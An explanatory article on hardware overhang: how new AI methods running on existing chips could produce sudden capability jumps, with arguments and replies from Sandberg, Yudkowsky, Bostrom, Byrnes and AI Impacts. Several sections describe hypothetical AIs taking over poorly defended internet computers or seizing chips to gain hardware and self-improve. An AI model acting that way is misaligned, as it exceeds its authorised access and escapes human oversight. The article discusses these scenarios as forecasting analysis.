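# Hardware overhang: sudden jumps in AI capability from new methods on existing hardware

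## What hardware overhang means and how a jump is measured

In AI forecasting, hardware overhang is existing computing hardware that could run much more capable AI, or many more copies of it, as soon as someone finds a suitable method. A method here means anything, apart from the hardware itself, that changes what AI does with a given computer, such as a training algorithm, a model design or a way of using a model after training.

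Forecasters care about hardware overhang because it affects how fast AI could improve. A chip factory takes years to build, so progress that has to wait for more chips is slow enough to watch. A new method that runs on existing chips can take effect about as fast as people can write and install the software. Forecasters disagree on how likely such a jump is, partly because writers use "overhang" for different things and a jump that looks large on one measure can disappear on another.

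### Compute and efficiency

AI researchers measure calculation, or "compute", in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. Training compute is the total calculation used to produce a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. Inference compute is the calculation used to run the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Developers pay for training once per model and for inference every time someone uses the model.

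Better methods reduce the compute needed both to train a model and to run it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency by how much compute either task takes at a given level of performance. If an old method needed 1,000 units of compute to reach some test score and a new one needs 250, efficiency has risen fourfold.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so those 250 units equal 1,000 units used with the old method. In an example from outside AI, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, cited on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

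Measuring a jump always requires a point of comparison. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared the compute used to train 2018 models with the compute that 2012 models would have needed to reach the same capabilities through scaling. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats effective compute as relative to a specific model and performance test. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

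Multiplying in this way assumes that an improvement increases efficiency by the same factor at every compute budget, and recent work casts doubt on that. Suppose that capability = k × log(compute) + b, where compute is the amount used in training. A method that raises b brings the same gain at every budget, while a method that raises k brings a gain that grows with the budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes both possibilities and bases its estimates on the first, but leaves a direct test to later work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains depended strongly on scale. Developers who kept scaling up at the frontier of compute gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, and smaller developers gained far less.

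The usual formula for AI capability is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so a tenfold better method always brings a tenfold gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and capability stalls at T². One formula that behaves this way is C = T × the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing. If real methods were like this, existing hardware would cap the jump that any discovery could produce. But the paper also allows that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time. With hardware fixed, they might have looked for other methods, and nobody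 knows what they would have found.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute as a useful simplification despite these problems. That seems fair, as long as readers remember that the single number represents a relationship that changes with scale.

### What people have meant by overhang

The term "hardware overhang" was in use by October 2010, when Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarised a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. If AI is software-limited, meaning that it is held back by a lack of methods rather than hardware, computers keep improving while researchers search for those methods, and the first human-level AI arrives on machines much better than it needs. Sandberg wrote that its owners could then run many copies, or fast or big versions. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, used the term in a talk the following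 spring. Wood's *Future technology* (2011) reported that Tallinn expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence requires.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Later writers often start from this definition. In an overhang, once there is one such system, there are probably a great many. If the software instead comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful AI costs a lot to run and stays rare for a time.

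This definition concerns running AI, and an overhang of this kind can exist without a dramatic new method because training usually takes far more compute than inference. A developer who trains a model on 10,000 chips and needs 10 to run each copy can run 1,000 copies as soon as training ends. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog has since remarked that this usage has become less common, but thought the mismatch worth noticing because one training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's files being able to run it at scale.

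By 2023 people were using "hardware overhang" in ways that went well beyond its original definition. *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) describes the different answers Zach Stein-Perlman got when he asked friends what the term meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim depends entirely on which methods one has in mind. He preferred to say that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, from the same year, similarly focuses on how much leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were free to do so.

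Spending or the end of a restriction can release that sort of overhang without a new discovery. This is why the term also comes up in debates about catch-up after a pause, when training resumes on hardware that improved in the meantime.

One reply to Stein-Perlman defended a sense of the term much closer to a sudden jump. The commenter wanted a name for the possibility that researchers are one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) on far less compute than the largest training runs to date. The commenter conceded that the concept is fuzzy, because even someone who knew every possible AGI design would be unsure how long people would take to think of the right one. This looks like the correct answer to Stein-Perlman's objection. Its drawback is that it depends on how likely anyone is to find a better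 method soon. Such a method almost certainly exists, but that likelihood is hard to estimate, and counting chips does not help.

The same discussion also distinguishes overhangs before AGI from overhangs after it. There is an overhang before AGI if someone could invent an algorithm that reaches AGI before training runs grow to the largest size developers could attain. That might be true because current methods, with some obvious adjustments, would suffice with more scaling, or because important insights are within reach. An overhang after AGI is the room for improvement that remains once the first such system exists, assuming its builders used methods far from the best possible. The commenter first described this as a gap in compute, then corrected it to the gap between the intelligence that people get from a given amount of training compute and the intelligence that AI-assisted research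 could soon get from the same amount. The correction matters because it holds hardware constant. If AI closes that gap by improving AI methods at an accelerating pace, forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

"Capability overhang", unlike hardware overhang, refers to the unused abilities of models already in service. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) cites as evidence that ChatGPT subscribers at the 95th percentile of use draw on seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median subscriber to the same plan. OpenAI, which sells that usage, concedes that this measure is an imperfect proxy. Better habits and training for users could close much of such a gap without new methods or chips.

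Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, earlier used the phrase to mean abilities that nobody knows about when a model is released, and Willison (2023) quotes him on this in relation to GPT-4. This sense is harder to separate from hardware overhang, because a technique that draws hidden abilities out of a trained model is itself a method. Some writers call this an "elicitation overhang". One contributor to *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that it has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, as developers have used reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks) to bring out the abilities that were easy to reach.

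### The comparison with a phase change

People who expect a sudden jump in AI capability sometimes compare it to water boiling. At sea-level pressure, water stays liquid as it warms from 50°C to 99°C, but at 101°C it is steam. In *Hard takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence might have a similar threshold. Humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees despite being closely related to them, and he took this as a slight hint that a machine could become far more powerful "once the last gear is added". He also thought that hardware had advanced so far beyond theory that getting AI right could produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt".

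Language models offer a partial parallel. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), developers often find that one model consistently fails a task, but a successor trained the same way at five or ten times the scale succeeds.

The parallel is loose in several ways. Five or ten times the scale is not a small change in conditions. The examples also vary the scale while using the same method, whereas a hardware overhang involves new methods on existing hardware. And physicists can measure temperature and predict when water will boil, but no one has a comparable measure for methods or knows the point at which intelligence would jump. One commenter under *Taboo "compute overhang"* used the image of plutonium nearing critical mass to argue for gradual change, in which partly capable systems speed up research and attract money long before AGI exists.

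Supercooled water is a somewhat better analogy for hardware overhang. Pure water can stay liquid below 0°C until a speck of ice triggers freezing, and then much of it freezes within moments. The supercooling corresponds to the existing hardware and the speck of ice to the new method. The analogy is limited because chemists can calculate how much of the water will freeze, whereas the size of a jump in AI capability is disputed.

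### One method and a million chips

Suppose the world has a million AI chips and one copy of some system needs 1,000 of them to run, so all the chips together can run 1,000 copies. Someone then finds a method that lets each copy run on 10 chips with no loss of quality.

| Use of the million chips | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| As many copies as possible | 1,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
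| 1,000 copies, each as fast as possible | normal speed | up to 100 times normal speed |
| One system on all the chips | 1,000 times the minimum hardware | 100,000 times the minimum hardware |

Running more copies of an AI model produces more work of the same quality. A hundred thousand copies can answer a hundred times as many questions at once as a thousand can, but a problem too hard for one copy may well be too hard for all of them.

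If a copy's calculation could be divided evenly among a hundred times as many chips, the copy would run fast enough to finish a year's work in under four days. Often it can't be, because some steps have to follow others. *GATE* lists this limit among the things effective compute leaves out.

Building a single stronger system is the most speculative of these uses. How much stronger it would be depends on how capability rises with compute, which is not known from the example. The owners would also probably have to train a new, larger model first.

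The effect also depends on whether the method saves compute in training or in running models. If it saves compute only in training, the world can still run only 1,000 copies, but developers can produce new models with far less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inference gains immediately reduce the compute needed to run models, while training gains are applied in the next training run.

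If the world has a million chips, the laboratory that discovers a new method may have only some of them. Stein-Perlman argues that forecasts should be based on the hardware a laboratory uses or could use, not on the global supply. A company with 50,000 chips would go from 50 copies to 5,000. This is the same hundredfold gain from a much smaller base, and the company would have to buy, rent or seize the rest of the world's chips to use them.

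### Sizing a jump in years

Forecasters need a common unit to compare jumps across technologies, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses years. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level its past trend predicted. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the previous rate that would have brought the same improvement. In its example, ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years of progress.

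In a hypothetical example, a test score has risen by 4 points a year for a decade and now stands at 60. At that rate, it would reach 64 next year, but a new method raises it to 88. Dividing the 24-point excess by 4 points a year gives a discontinuity of six years.

Many measures in computing grow by a constant factor each year. For these, the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate is log(gain over trend) ÷ log(yearly factor). If efficiency has been improving threefold a year, a sudden hundredfold gain equals about 4.2 years of progress. If it has been improving 1.5-fold a year, the same gain equals more than eleven years. A very large improvement can therefore be only a small discontinuity in a field that is already improving quickly.

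The choice of measure can matter even more. In the example of the million chips, the number of chips needed per copy might have been falling threefold a year, while the number of copies the world could run was growing tenfold a year because people were also building more chips. The new method would then equal 4.2 years of progress in efficiency but two years of growth in the number of copies. A test that scores a single copy would show no jump, because the quality of each copy has not changed.

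AI Impacts acknowledge that identifying the past trend takes some judgement. This is harder for AI methods, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that the apparent rate of past progress depends on the baseline one picks. AI Impacts also exclude measures that start from zero. For example, the first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress even though the change is unimportant.

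Some rapid changes would not count as discontinuities. In an intelligence explosion, each step might be only a little faster than the one before, so no single advance would stand far above the trend, even if the whole sequence took a few months and seemed like a single event to everyone outside the laboratory. Steady progress can also have a sudden effect. For example, boats may improve for centuries with no jump in any technical measure until one of them can reach the next island.

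## The argument for a sudden jump and the replies to it

Some early forecasters of AI, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, reasoned from hardware to a date. Computers were getting cheaper exponentially, so a machine with the processing power of a human brain would be inexpensive within a few decades, and they expected the software to follow. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered what would happen if the hardware arrived on time and the software did not. ("Singularity" is an older name for a period of AI progress too fast for people to predict.)

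### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

As Shulman and Sandberg state it, the forecasters' argument has two premises. The first is that exponential improvement in hardware will deliver cheap processing power exceeding that of the human brain within the next several decades. The second is that if such power were cheap, researchers would probably develop software with broadly human-level abilities, and then superhuman ones, within two decades. The forecasters conclude that human-level AI should exist before 2060. Sandberg's blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, also includes the premise that human-level AI would set off an intelligence explosion.

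Sandberg found the hardware premise plausible. He thought an intelligence explosion moderately plausible, since owners can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and evolution did not shape people for AI research. The argument is weakest in moving from hardware to software, because people can have fast computers without knowing how to write an intelligent program. He and Shulman found that by 2010 better hardware had helped with computer vision, text processing and chess, but that its effect was weak in many areas. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. That record predates modern neural networks, which improve much more reliably with compute, so it is weaker evidence now than it was then.

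They blamed a serial bottleneck in research. AI needs rare new ideas, and hiring more researchers does not produce them proportionally faster. Ten thousand people working on a problem for one year probably can't match a thousand people working on it for ten. Experiments also take time, and researchers often can't move on until they have the results.

What happens next depends on whether hardware or methods are the limiting factor. If hardware is the limit, someone builds the first human-level AI as soon as a large enough computer becomes affordable. Sandberg imagined it running on a future counterpart of the Sequoia supercomputer or of Google's servers. That one system uses nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, which leaves little for extra copies. Growth can then be only about as fast as hardware improvement, which Sandberg took to follow Moore's law, the long-running trend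 of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years.

If AI progress is limited by methods rather than hardware, an overhang builds up while researchers search for the right method, and a longer search leads to a bigger jump. Suppose that affordable computing power doubles every two years. A method that arrives just as the hardware becomes sufficient lets its owner run one human-level AI. If the same method arrives ten years later, its owner can run 32 copies, and if it arrives twenty years later, about a thousand.

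Optimists about software should therefore expect an early transition that starts gradually, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. His view counts against believing both that AI is far off because researchers lack the ideas and that there will be plenty of time to adapt when it comes.

This argument assumes that human-level AI needs a fixed amount of hardware, but developers may be able to make up for poor methods with more hardware, as the idea of effective compute implies. If so, a developer whose program needs 1,000 machines would not wait for a version that needs ten. The first human-level AI would be an inefficient program on the largest computer anyone could afford, and it would leave little hardware to spare however late it came. The transition could then easily be both late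 and smooth. An overhang would build up before that point only if developers lacked something that extra hardware could not replace. They might lack rare insights, but that is a claim about how methods improve, and it does not follow from AI being late.

Sandberg also worried that, after decades of disappointing progress, few institutions would be ready for a sudden breakthrough, and that the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to neglect safety. He considered slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to. He also considered working on the missing software now, though he presumed this would be very hard. Finally, he suggested pursuing brain emulation, or running a detailed copy of a brain's structure on a computer, but an overhang could build up there too if neuroscience turned out to be the bottleneck.

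### What a slow AI could do with more hardware

Shulman and Sandberg's jump begins with a finished human-level AI. In *Hard takeoff*, published two years earlier, Yudkowsky described how a jump could begin with a system making very slow progress. He imagined a fairly sophisticated AI on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take another fifty years. It could then get more computing power by examining the code of operating systems and routers and taking over poorly defended computers on the internet, or by finding profitable work and renting the computing power legally.

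Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might speed up such an AI's self-improvement only tenfold, which would still cut fifty years of work to five. Each improvement would also apply to 10,000 times as much hardware, which would make further improvements more likely. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same material can start a chain reaction.

In this scenario, the AI suddenly gains access to more hardware, while its methods stay the same at first. The scenario therefore extends the idea of an overhang to computers that belong to other people. It also requires an AI that can already improve itself. Yudkowsky did not expect extra hardware to help a stupid program much.

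He thought biology gave some reason to expect large gains from making one mind bigger. Brains in the human lineage grew about fivefold over roughly five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected less from adding separate minds, since four chimpanzees together cannot match one human. However, the computers in his example are scattered across the internet, and the slow connections between them would make it hard to run a single large mind on them all.

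Yudkowsky also suspected a subtler overhang in the speed of individual steps. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, while processors in 2008 ran at 2 billion cycles a second. A brain that has to react within a second can therefore take only about 100 steps in sequence, and he suspected that much of its parallel activity merely makes up for this slowness. If so, a well-programmed computer cluster of moderate size could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. One commenter rejected this outright, arguing that the brain's parallel activity is real computation, more like that of a graphics chip. Yudkowsky had no working program to test his idea.

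Yudkowsky expected the largest break to come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to do the research itself. He thought progress would then either fizzle out or become extremely fast, because a pace that people could comfortably follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also thought that no mathematics could predict the path in detail. A commenter replied that he therefore could not rule out a slower path either. Yudkowsky answered that someone who cannot predict where an asteroid will go can still estimate the size of the small region it must pass through to hit Earth. This answer works only if the range of gradual outcomes is narrow, which is what the two sides disagree about.

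Later writers developed the part of the argument about idle hardware. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They described a scenario in which cheap computing power accumulates while AI software proves very difficult to develop, so that copies of the AI could outnumber people soon after it is finished.

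In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discussed hardware overhang as part of a broader account of how quickly AI might improve. He distinguished the effort that goes into improving a system from its "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Idle hardware lowers recalcitrance because the owners can get more from an AI by running it on more machines. Bostrom also suggested that researchers might miss one key insight for years while working out everything else. Once someone found it, AI might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

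Philosopher David Thorstad objects to a different part of Bostrom's case. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was growing all along. This weakens the inference that smarter AI designers would keep shortening the doubling time, but it does not affect the argument from idle hardware.

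### An undiscovered kind of AI

The recent success of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, makes a late breakthrough on idle hardware seem less likely, because their developers already use enormous amounts of compute and the models have improved over many generations. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) nevertheless defends a version of that scenario. Byrnes believes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every domain. He expects researchers to reach it with a different kind of AI that works more like the human brain.

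Byrnes's main evidence is the brain's cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and the instructions for building it fit in a small genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which has changed little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet found.

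If he is right, existing hardware is far more than enough. He guesses that a researcher could train a human-level AI from scratch on roughly a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so that would be around 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Existing chips could then run hundreds of millions of such AIs at human speed.

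He also expects the last stage of development to be very short. He estimates that getting from the point where this new kind of AI first does anything impressive to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. This would take two years at most, and possibly no time at all, because a single training run might produce both. The jump does not depend on AI improving itself, because what Bostrom calls recalcitrance would be so low that ordinary human effort would be enough.

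One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come years after they become possible, but he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples show that a simple idea can go unused for a long time, although suitcase design never received billions of dollars a year in research funding, as AI does. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is a better comparison because it carries a million-dollar prize, and Byrnes points out that its proof could still turn out to be elegant.

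Another objection comes from a commenter on Byrnes's post, who notes that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, and that these match it without substantially exceeding it. The commenter takes this to mean that most of the gains come from scaling, and that today's methods may already contain much of what Byrnes hopes to find in the cortex. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes responds to the related idea that AI advances through a long series of efficiency improvements. To the extent that this is true of LLMs, he thinks it reflects their dependence on data and compute and would not carry over to brain-like AI.

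The cortex shows that a physical system can learn very efficiently, but it does not show how soon people will work out how to build one, or that their first successful version will be nearly as efficient. Byrnes does not argue in the post for his claim that LLMs will fall short, and he refers readers to his other work for the low compute estimate. He thinks the new kind of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

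### The AI Impacts replies

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a discontinuity around the arrival of AGI and found none convincing, though it considers the question open. Because large discontinuities are rare in technology, it wants a specific reason to expect one from AI.

AI Impacts' most direct reply to the overhang argument is that easy copying does not by itself cause a sudden jump. Once developers have built one AGI they can easily make many more, which might seem bound to make the world's total machine intelligence leap. But almost every product takes much more effort to develop than to reproduce, and software is especially easy to copy, so if copying alone caused discontinuities, they would be everywhere. AI Impacts give the example of a new audio player, which may spread to millions of machines but replaces a slightly worse player on each one.

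They accept that human-level AGI software would be different if it appeared today, because it would be much better than what most computers do now and might spread quickly. But the software itself would then already be a discontinuity. They conclude that copying can amplify a jump with another cause, but that it is hard to see how copying could start one.

This seems right about copying. If 100,000 copies of a program replace 100,000 copies of one that did 2% less work, total output rises by about 2%. The reply is less effective against a method that lets each copy run on a hundredth of the computing power, because the same hardware could never have run as many copies of the old program. AI Impacts could still ask why that hundredfold saving should arrive all at once.

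Another argument for a jump is that searching for an AGI design might take far more compute than training one, and training far more than running a copy. By the time the search succeeded, there would be ample hardware to train the new design and run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts reply, much as before, that these systems would replace slightly worse ones, unless the search found a design far better than any earlier one. They are less confident here and allow that they may have missed a stronger version of the argument.

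The "one algorithm" argument gives a reason such a design might be found. If intelligence is simple and valuable, researchers might discover it in a few steps, or even one, and each step would bring enormous progress. Two reasons to think it is simple are that evolution found it relatively quickly and that a game like Go may already require most of the mental moves used in other intellectual work. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may also already be the algorithm, in which case the remaining work is mostly building enough hardware.

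AI Impacts reply that people have invented many simple things, and discontinuities are still rare. They would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions did tend to cause jumps. Byrnes tries to show the first with his account of the cortex, but his few examples of overlooked ideas do not establish the second.

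A jump could also come from a payoff threshold, where steady technical progress suddenly becomes much more valuable. AI Impacts replies with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose guns reach only 100 metres per second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster one. Bullet speed may then jump, but the gun costs so much more that neither the manufacturers nor their customers suddenly get much better value for money. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since their explosive power per kilogram rose abruptly but it is not obvious that their cost-effectiveness did.

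AI Impacts describes this reply as theoretical and does not know how well supported it is. The reply assumes that manufacturers can see the threshold in advance and get closer to it by spending money. If Shulman and Sandberg are right about the serial bottleneck, no amount of spending will reliably produce the missing idea, and whoever eventually finds it might spend very little.

A related argument puts the threshold at human ability, since an AI slightly better than people could suddenly take over a great deal of work. AI Impacts expect AI to overtake people at different times in different jobs, because people vary widely in skill and AI compares better with them on some tasks than on others. Some abilities might still jump when a machine replaces a person entirely, because it must first be adequate at every skill the job requires. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for all conditions,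 they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts reply that people can usually start using a machine's stronger skills earlier, as drivers already do when they use computers to navigate. They admit that this does not always work, since a human driver cannot make use of the quick reactions of a car that drives badly.

### Whether a weaker system would come first

In an online discussion in August 2019, one participant raised an objection specific to hardware overhang. Before any AI that becomes highly capable by using idle hardware, there should be a slightly earlier one with somewhat worse algorithms or training data. It could use the same hardware and would be only somewhat less capable, so the overhang would already be partly used up by the time the stronger system arrived.

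Another participant answered that the earlier AI would lack what it needs to exploit the hardware if it came before the crucial insight, and would already have made the jump if it came after.

The answer is valid if there is a single indivisible insight. But a new idea can work badly at first. Suppose that the insight allows a thousandfold gain in efficiency, but the first program to use it achieves only a tenfold gain. That program uses only a small part of the overhang. Later versions then reach a hundredfold and a thousandfold gain, which could take years or a few weeks.

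A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a similar case against Byrnes. Researchers will probably build a weaker version of the new kind of AI first and combine it with LLMs. This version might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain to match top experts, but large data centres could already supply it. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate big parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. On this view, existing hardware helps make the change more gradual, because developers can use it to run inefficient early versions.

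Byrnes replies that something would have to hold progress back between those early versions and superintelligence, allowing impressive results but preventing superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot see what that would be. The commenter answers that the remaining thousandfold gain in efficiency takes time to find.

The 2019 discussion also included a scenario in which an earlier, weaker AI might not make the jump less sudden. An AI that is good enough at hacking could use each computer it captures to help capture more, while one just below the necessary skill would fail to spread. A small difference in ability would then make a large difference in how much hardware an AI controls. The scenario resembles Yudkowsky's, except that skill at hacking takes the place of skill at self-improvement. But earlier, weaker attacks might prompt people to secure their machines.

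### Thresholds in intelligence

People have also used hardware overhang to argue for building AI faster. The argument is that if the most advanced AI always needs a large share of the world's computing power, there is never much idle hardware for a new method to exploit. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used it in 2023 and then began building far more computing hardware.

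They think intelligence probably has threshold effects. An AI that took up much of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, a thousand smarter AIs could be running at thousands of times the speed of human thought. To show how much room there is for improvement, they note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. They add that if training requires so much hardware, the same hardware can run many copies of the AI once training ends.

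Their point about training seems sound and does not depend on any threshold. Using every chip to train the largest possible model prevents one kind of overhang but creates the conditions for another. The comparison of electricity use shows that much more efficient thinking is physically possible, but gives little indication of how soon a method for existing chips might achieve it.

As evidence for thresholds, they cite the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence. They describe it as gradual from humanity's point of view but too fast for other animals to adapt meaningfully, and they do not call it discontinuous.

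AI Impacts doubts that we can learn much about AI from the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that early humans were disproportionately good at that. If it had selected for science and engineering, some creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains might have been only somewhat worse than people at both. AI developers do aim for such abilities, so they are more likely to produce systems with intermediate levels of ability.

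Much of humanity's success may also come from groups, whose members share what they learn through innovations such as language. If this sharing was the threshold, language models trained on human writing may already have partly crossed it. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky thought the decisive change might have been the brain's ability to model itself, or perhaps greater curiosity, in which case AI might not make a similar leap.

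AI Impacts also responds to the idea that human intelligence came mainly from larger brains and that AI could likewise leap ahead with more hardware. It argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains cheaply, developers would be using a lot of it long before they reached AGI. By 2026, developers were spending heavily on hardware, which reduces the scope for a jump through simple scaling but leaves more machines available if someone finds a much better method.

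### Facts that would decide the matter

Much of the disagreement is about whether the key insight arrives in one step. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that it probably won't, because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore combine something like twenty innovations, each of which makes an AI somewhat smarter, though the commenter allows that one of them might account for most of the value. Another reader points out that engineers who copy a finished machine work in a different order from those who developed it. People developed the steam engine from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in. Neuroscientists would need to understand the cortex much better to say which view is right.

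Even a single insight may not produce a sudden jump if weaker earlier versions are useful enough for people to adopt. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games from scratch, as a case where reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and going far beyond it took very little more. The commenter who expects weaker versions to come first estimates that going from skilled human play to far beyond it in Go would still take 30 to 300 times as much compute. That is a modest increase for a laboratory that starts on one graphics card and has an idle data centre, but a severe obstacle for one that already needs the whole data centre.

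Byrnes could be right even if forerunners exist, because he expects them to attract little attention while LLMs are better at everything useful. An early brain-like system would be evidence against him if it did valuable work that LLMs could not do and then took many years to improve.

The remaining disagreement is about how quickly people can switch hardware to a new use. In Byrnes's scenario, developers need to switch very little hardware to train the first system, since a few ordinary chips would be enough. Running hundreds of millions of copies is harder, because other people own most of the chips and are already using them.

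The new method also has to run well on existing chips. One of Byrnes's commenters argues that FLOP are a poor measure of this, because a brain-like system might depend more on moving data between many connected parts than on arithmetic. The commenter quotes an unchecked chatbot estimate that matching one human brain in this respect would take 5,000 modern graphics chips. If that is roughly right, a million chips would run about 200 brain-like systems, rather than the million implied by Byrnes's rate of about one chip per system.

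## Mathematical models of the jump

The simplest model of a jump treats effective compute as E = A × H, where H is a fixed stock of hardware and A is the efficiency of the best known method. If someone finds a method that multiplies A by 100, E also rises a hundredfold. Because the jump in A is an input, the model can't be used to estimate how likely such a discovery is.

To estimate the jump in capability, forecasters also need to know how capability responds to effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests, rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If a better method has the same effect as extra compute, multiplying efficiency by m adds about 6.5 × ln(m) points.

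A tenfold better training method would therefore add about 15 points, and a hundredfold better one about 30. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Under this mathematical model, the tenfold improvement could close nearly all of that gap in one training run with no extra chips. The model's weak point is its assumption that better methods and extra compute are interchangeable at every scale.

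### Effort divided by resistance

In Nick Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence*, intelligence (I) improves at a rate equal to effort (O) divided by recalcitrance (R), or resistance to improvement: dI/dt = O ÷ R.

With constant effort and resistance, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If the AI does the research itself, effort grows with intelligence, and intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster still if resistance is also inversely proportional to intelligence. The equation is then dI/dt = k × I², and its solution reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose constant human effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, and the system then takes over the research, starting at the same level of effort. In the model, its intelligence becomes infinite about two years and two months after the switch.

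In Bostrom's equation, spare hardware can lower resistance and also raise effort once its owners can run extra copies of the AI as researchers. But the equation doesn't specify how resistance changes as AI improves, so almost any path of progress is possible with a suitable choice. Later models try to estimate how resistance changes from data.

### Smooth progress with sharp results

A measure of AI capability can also jump when the underlying ability improves only gradually. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90%.

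If the error rate had been halving every year, the improvement from 95% to 99% would take a little over two years and would be exactly on trend. Someone who tracked only finished tasks would see success rise sixtyfold. The length of task that the AI completes half the time is a steadier measure. It rises from about 14 steps to 69, in line with the fivefold fall in errors. These figures hold only if mistakes are independent and final. An AI that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better.

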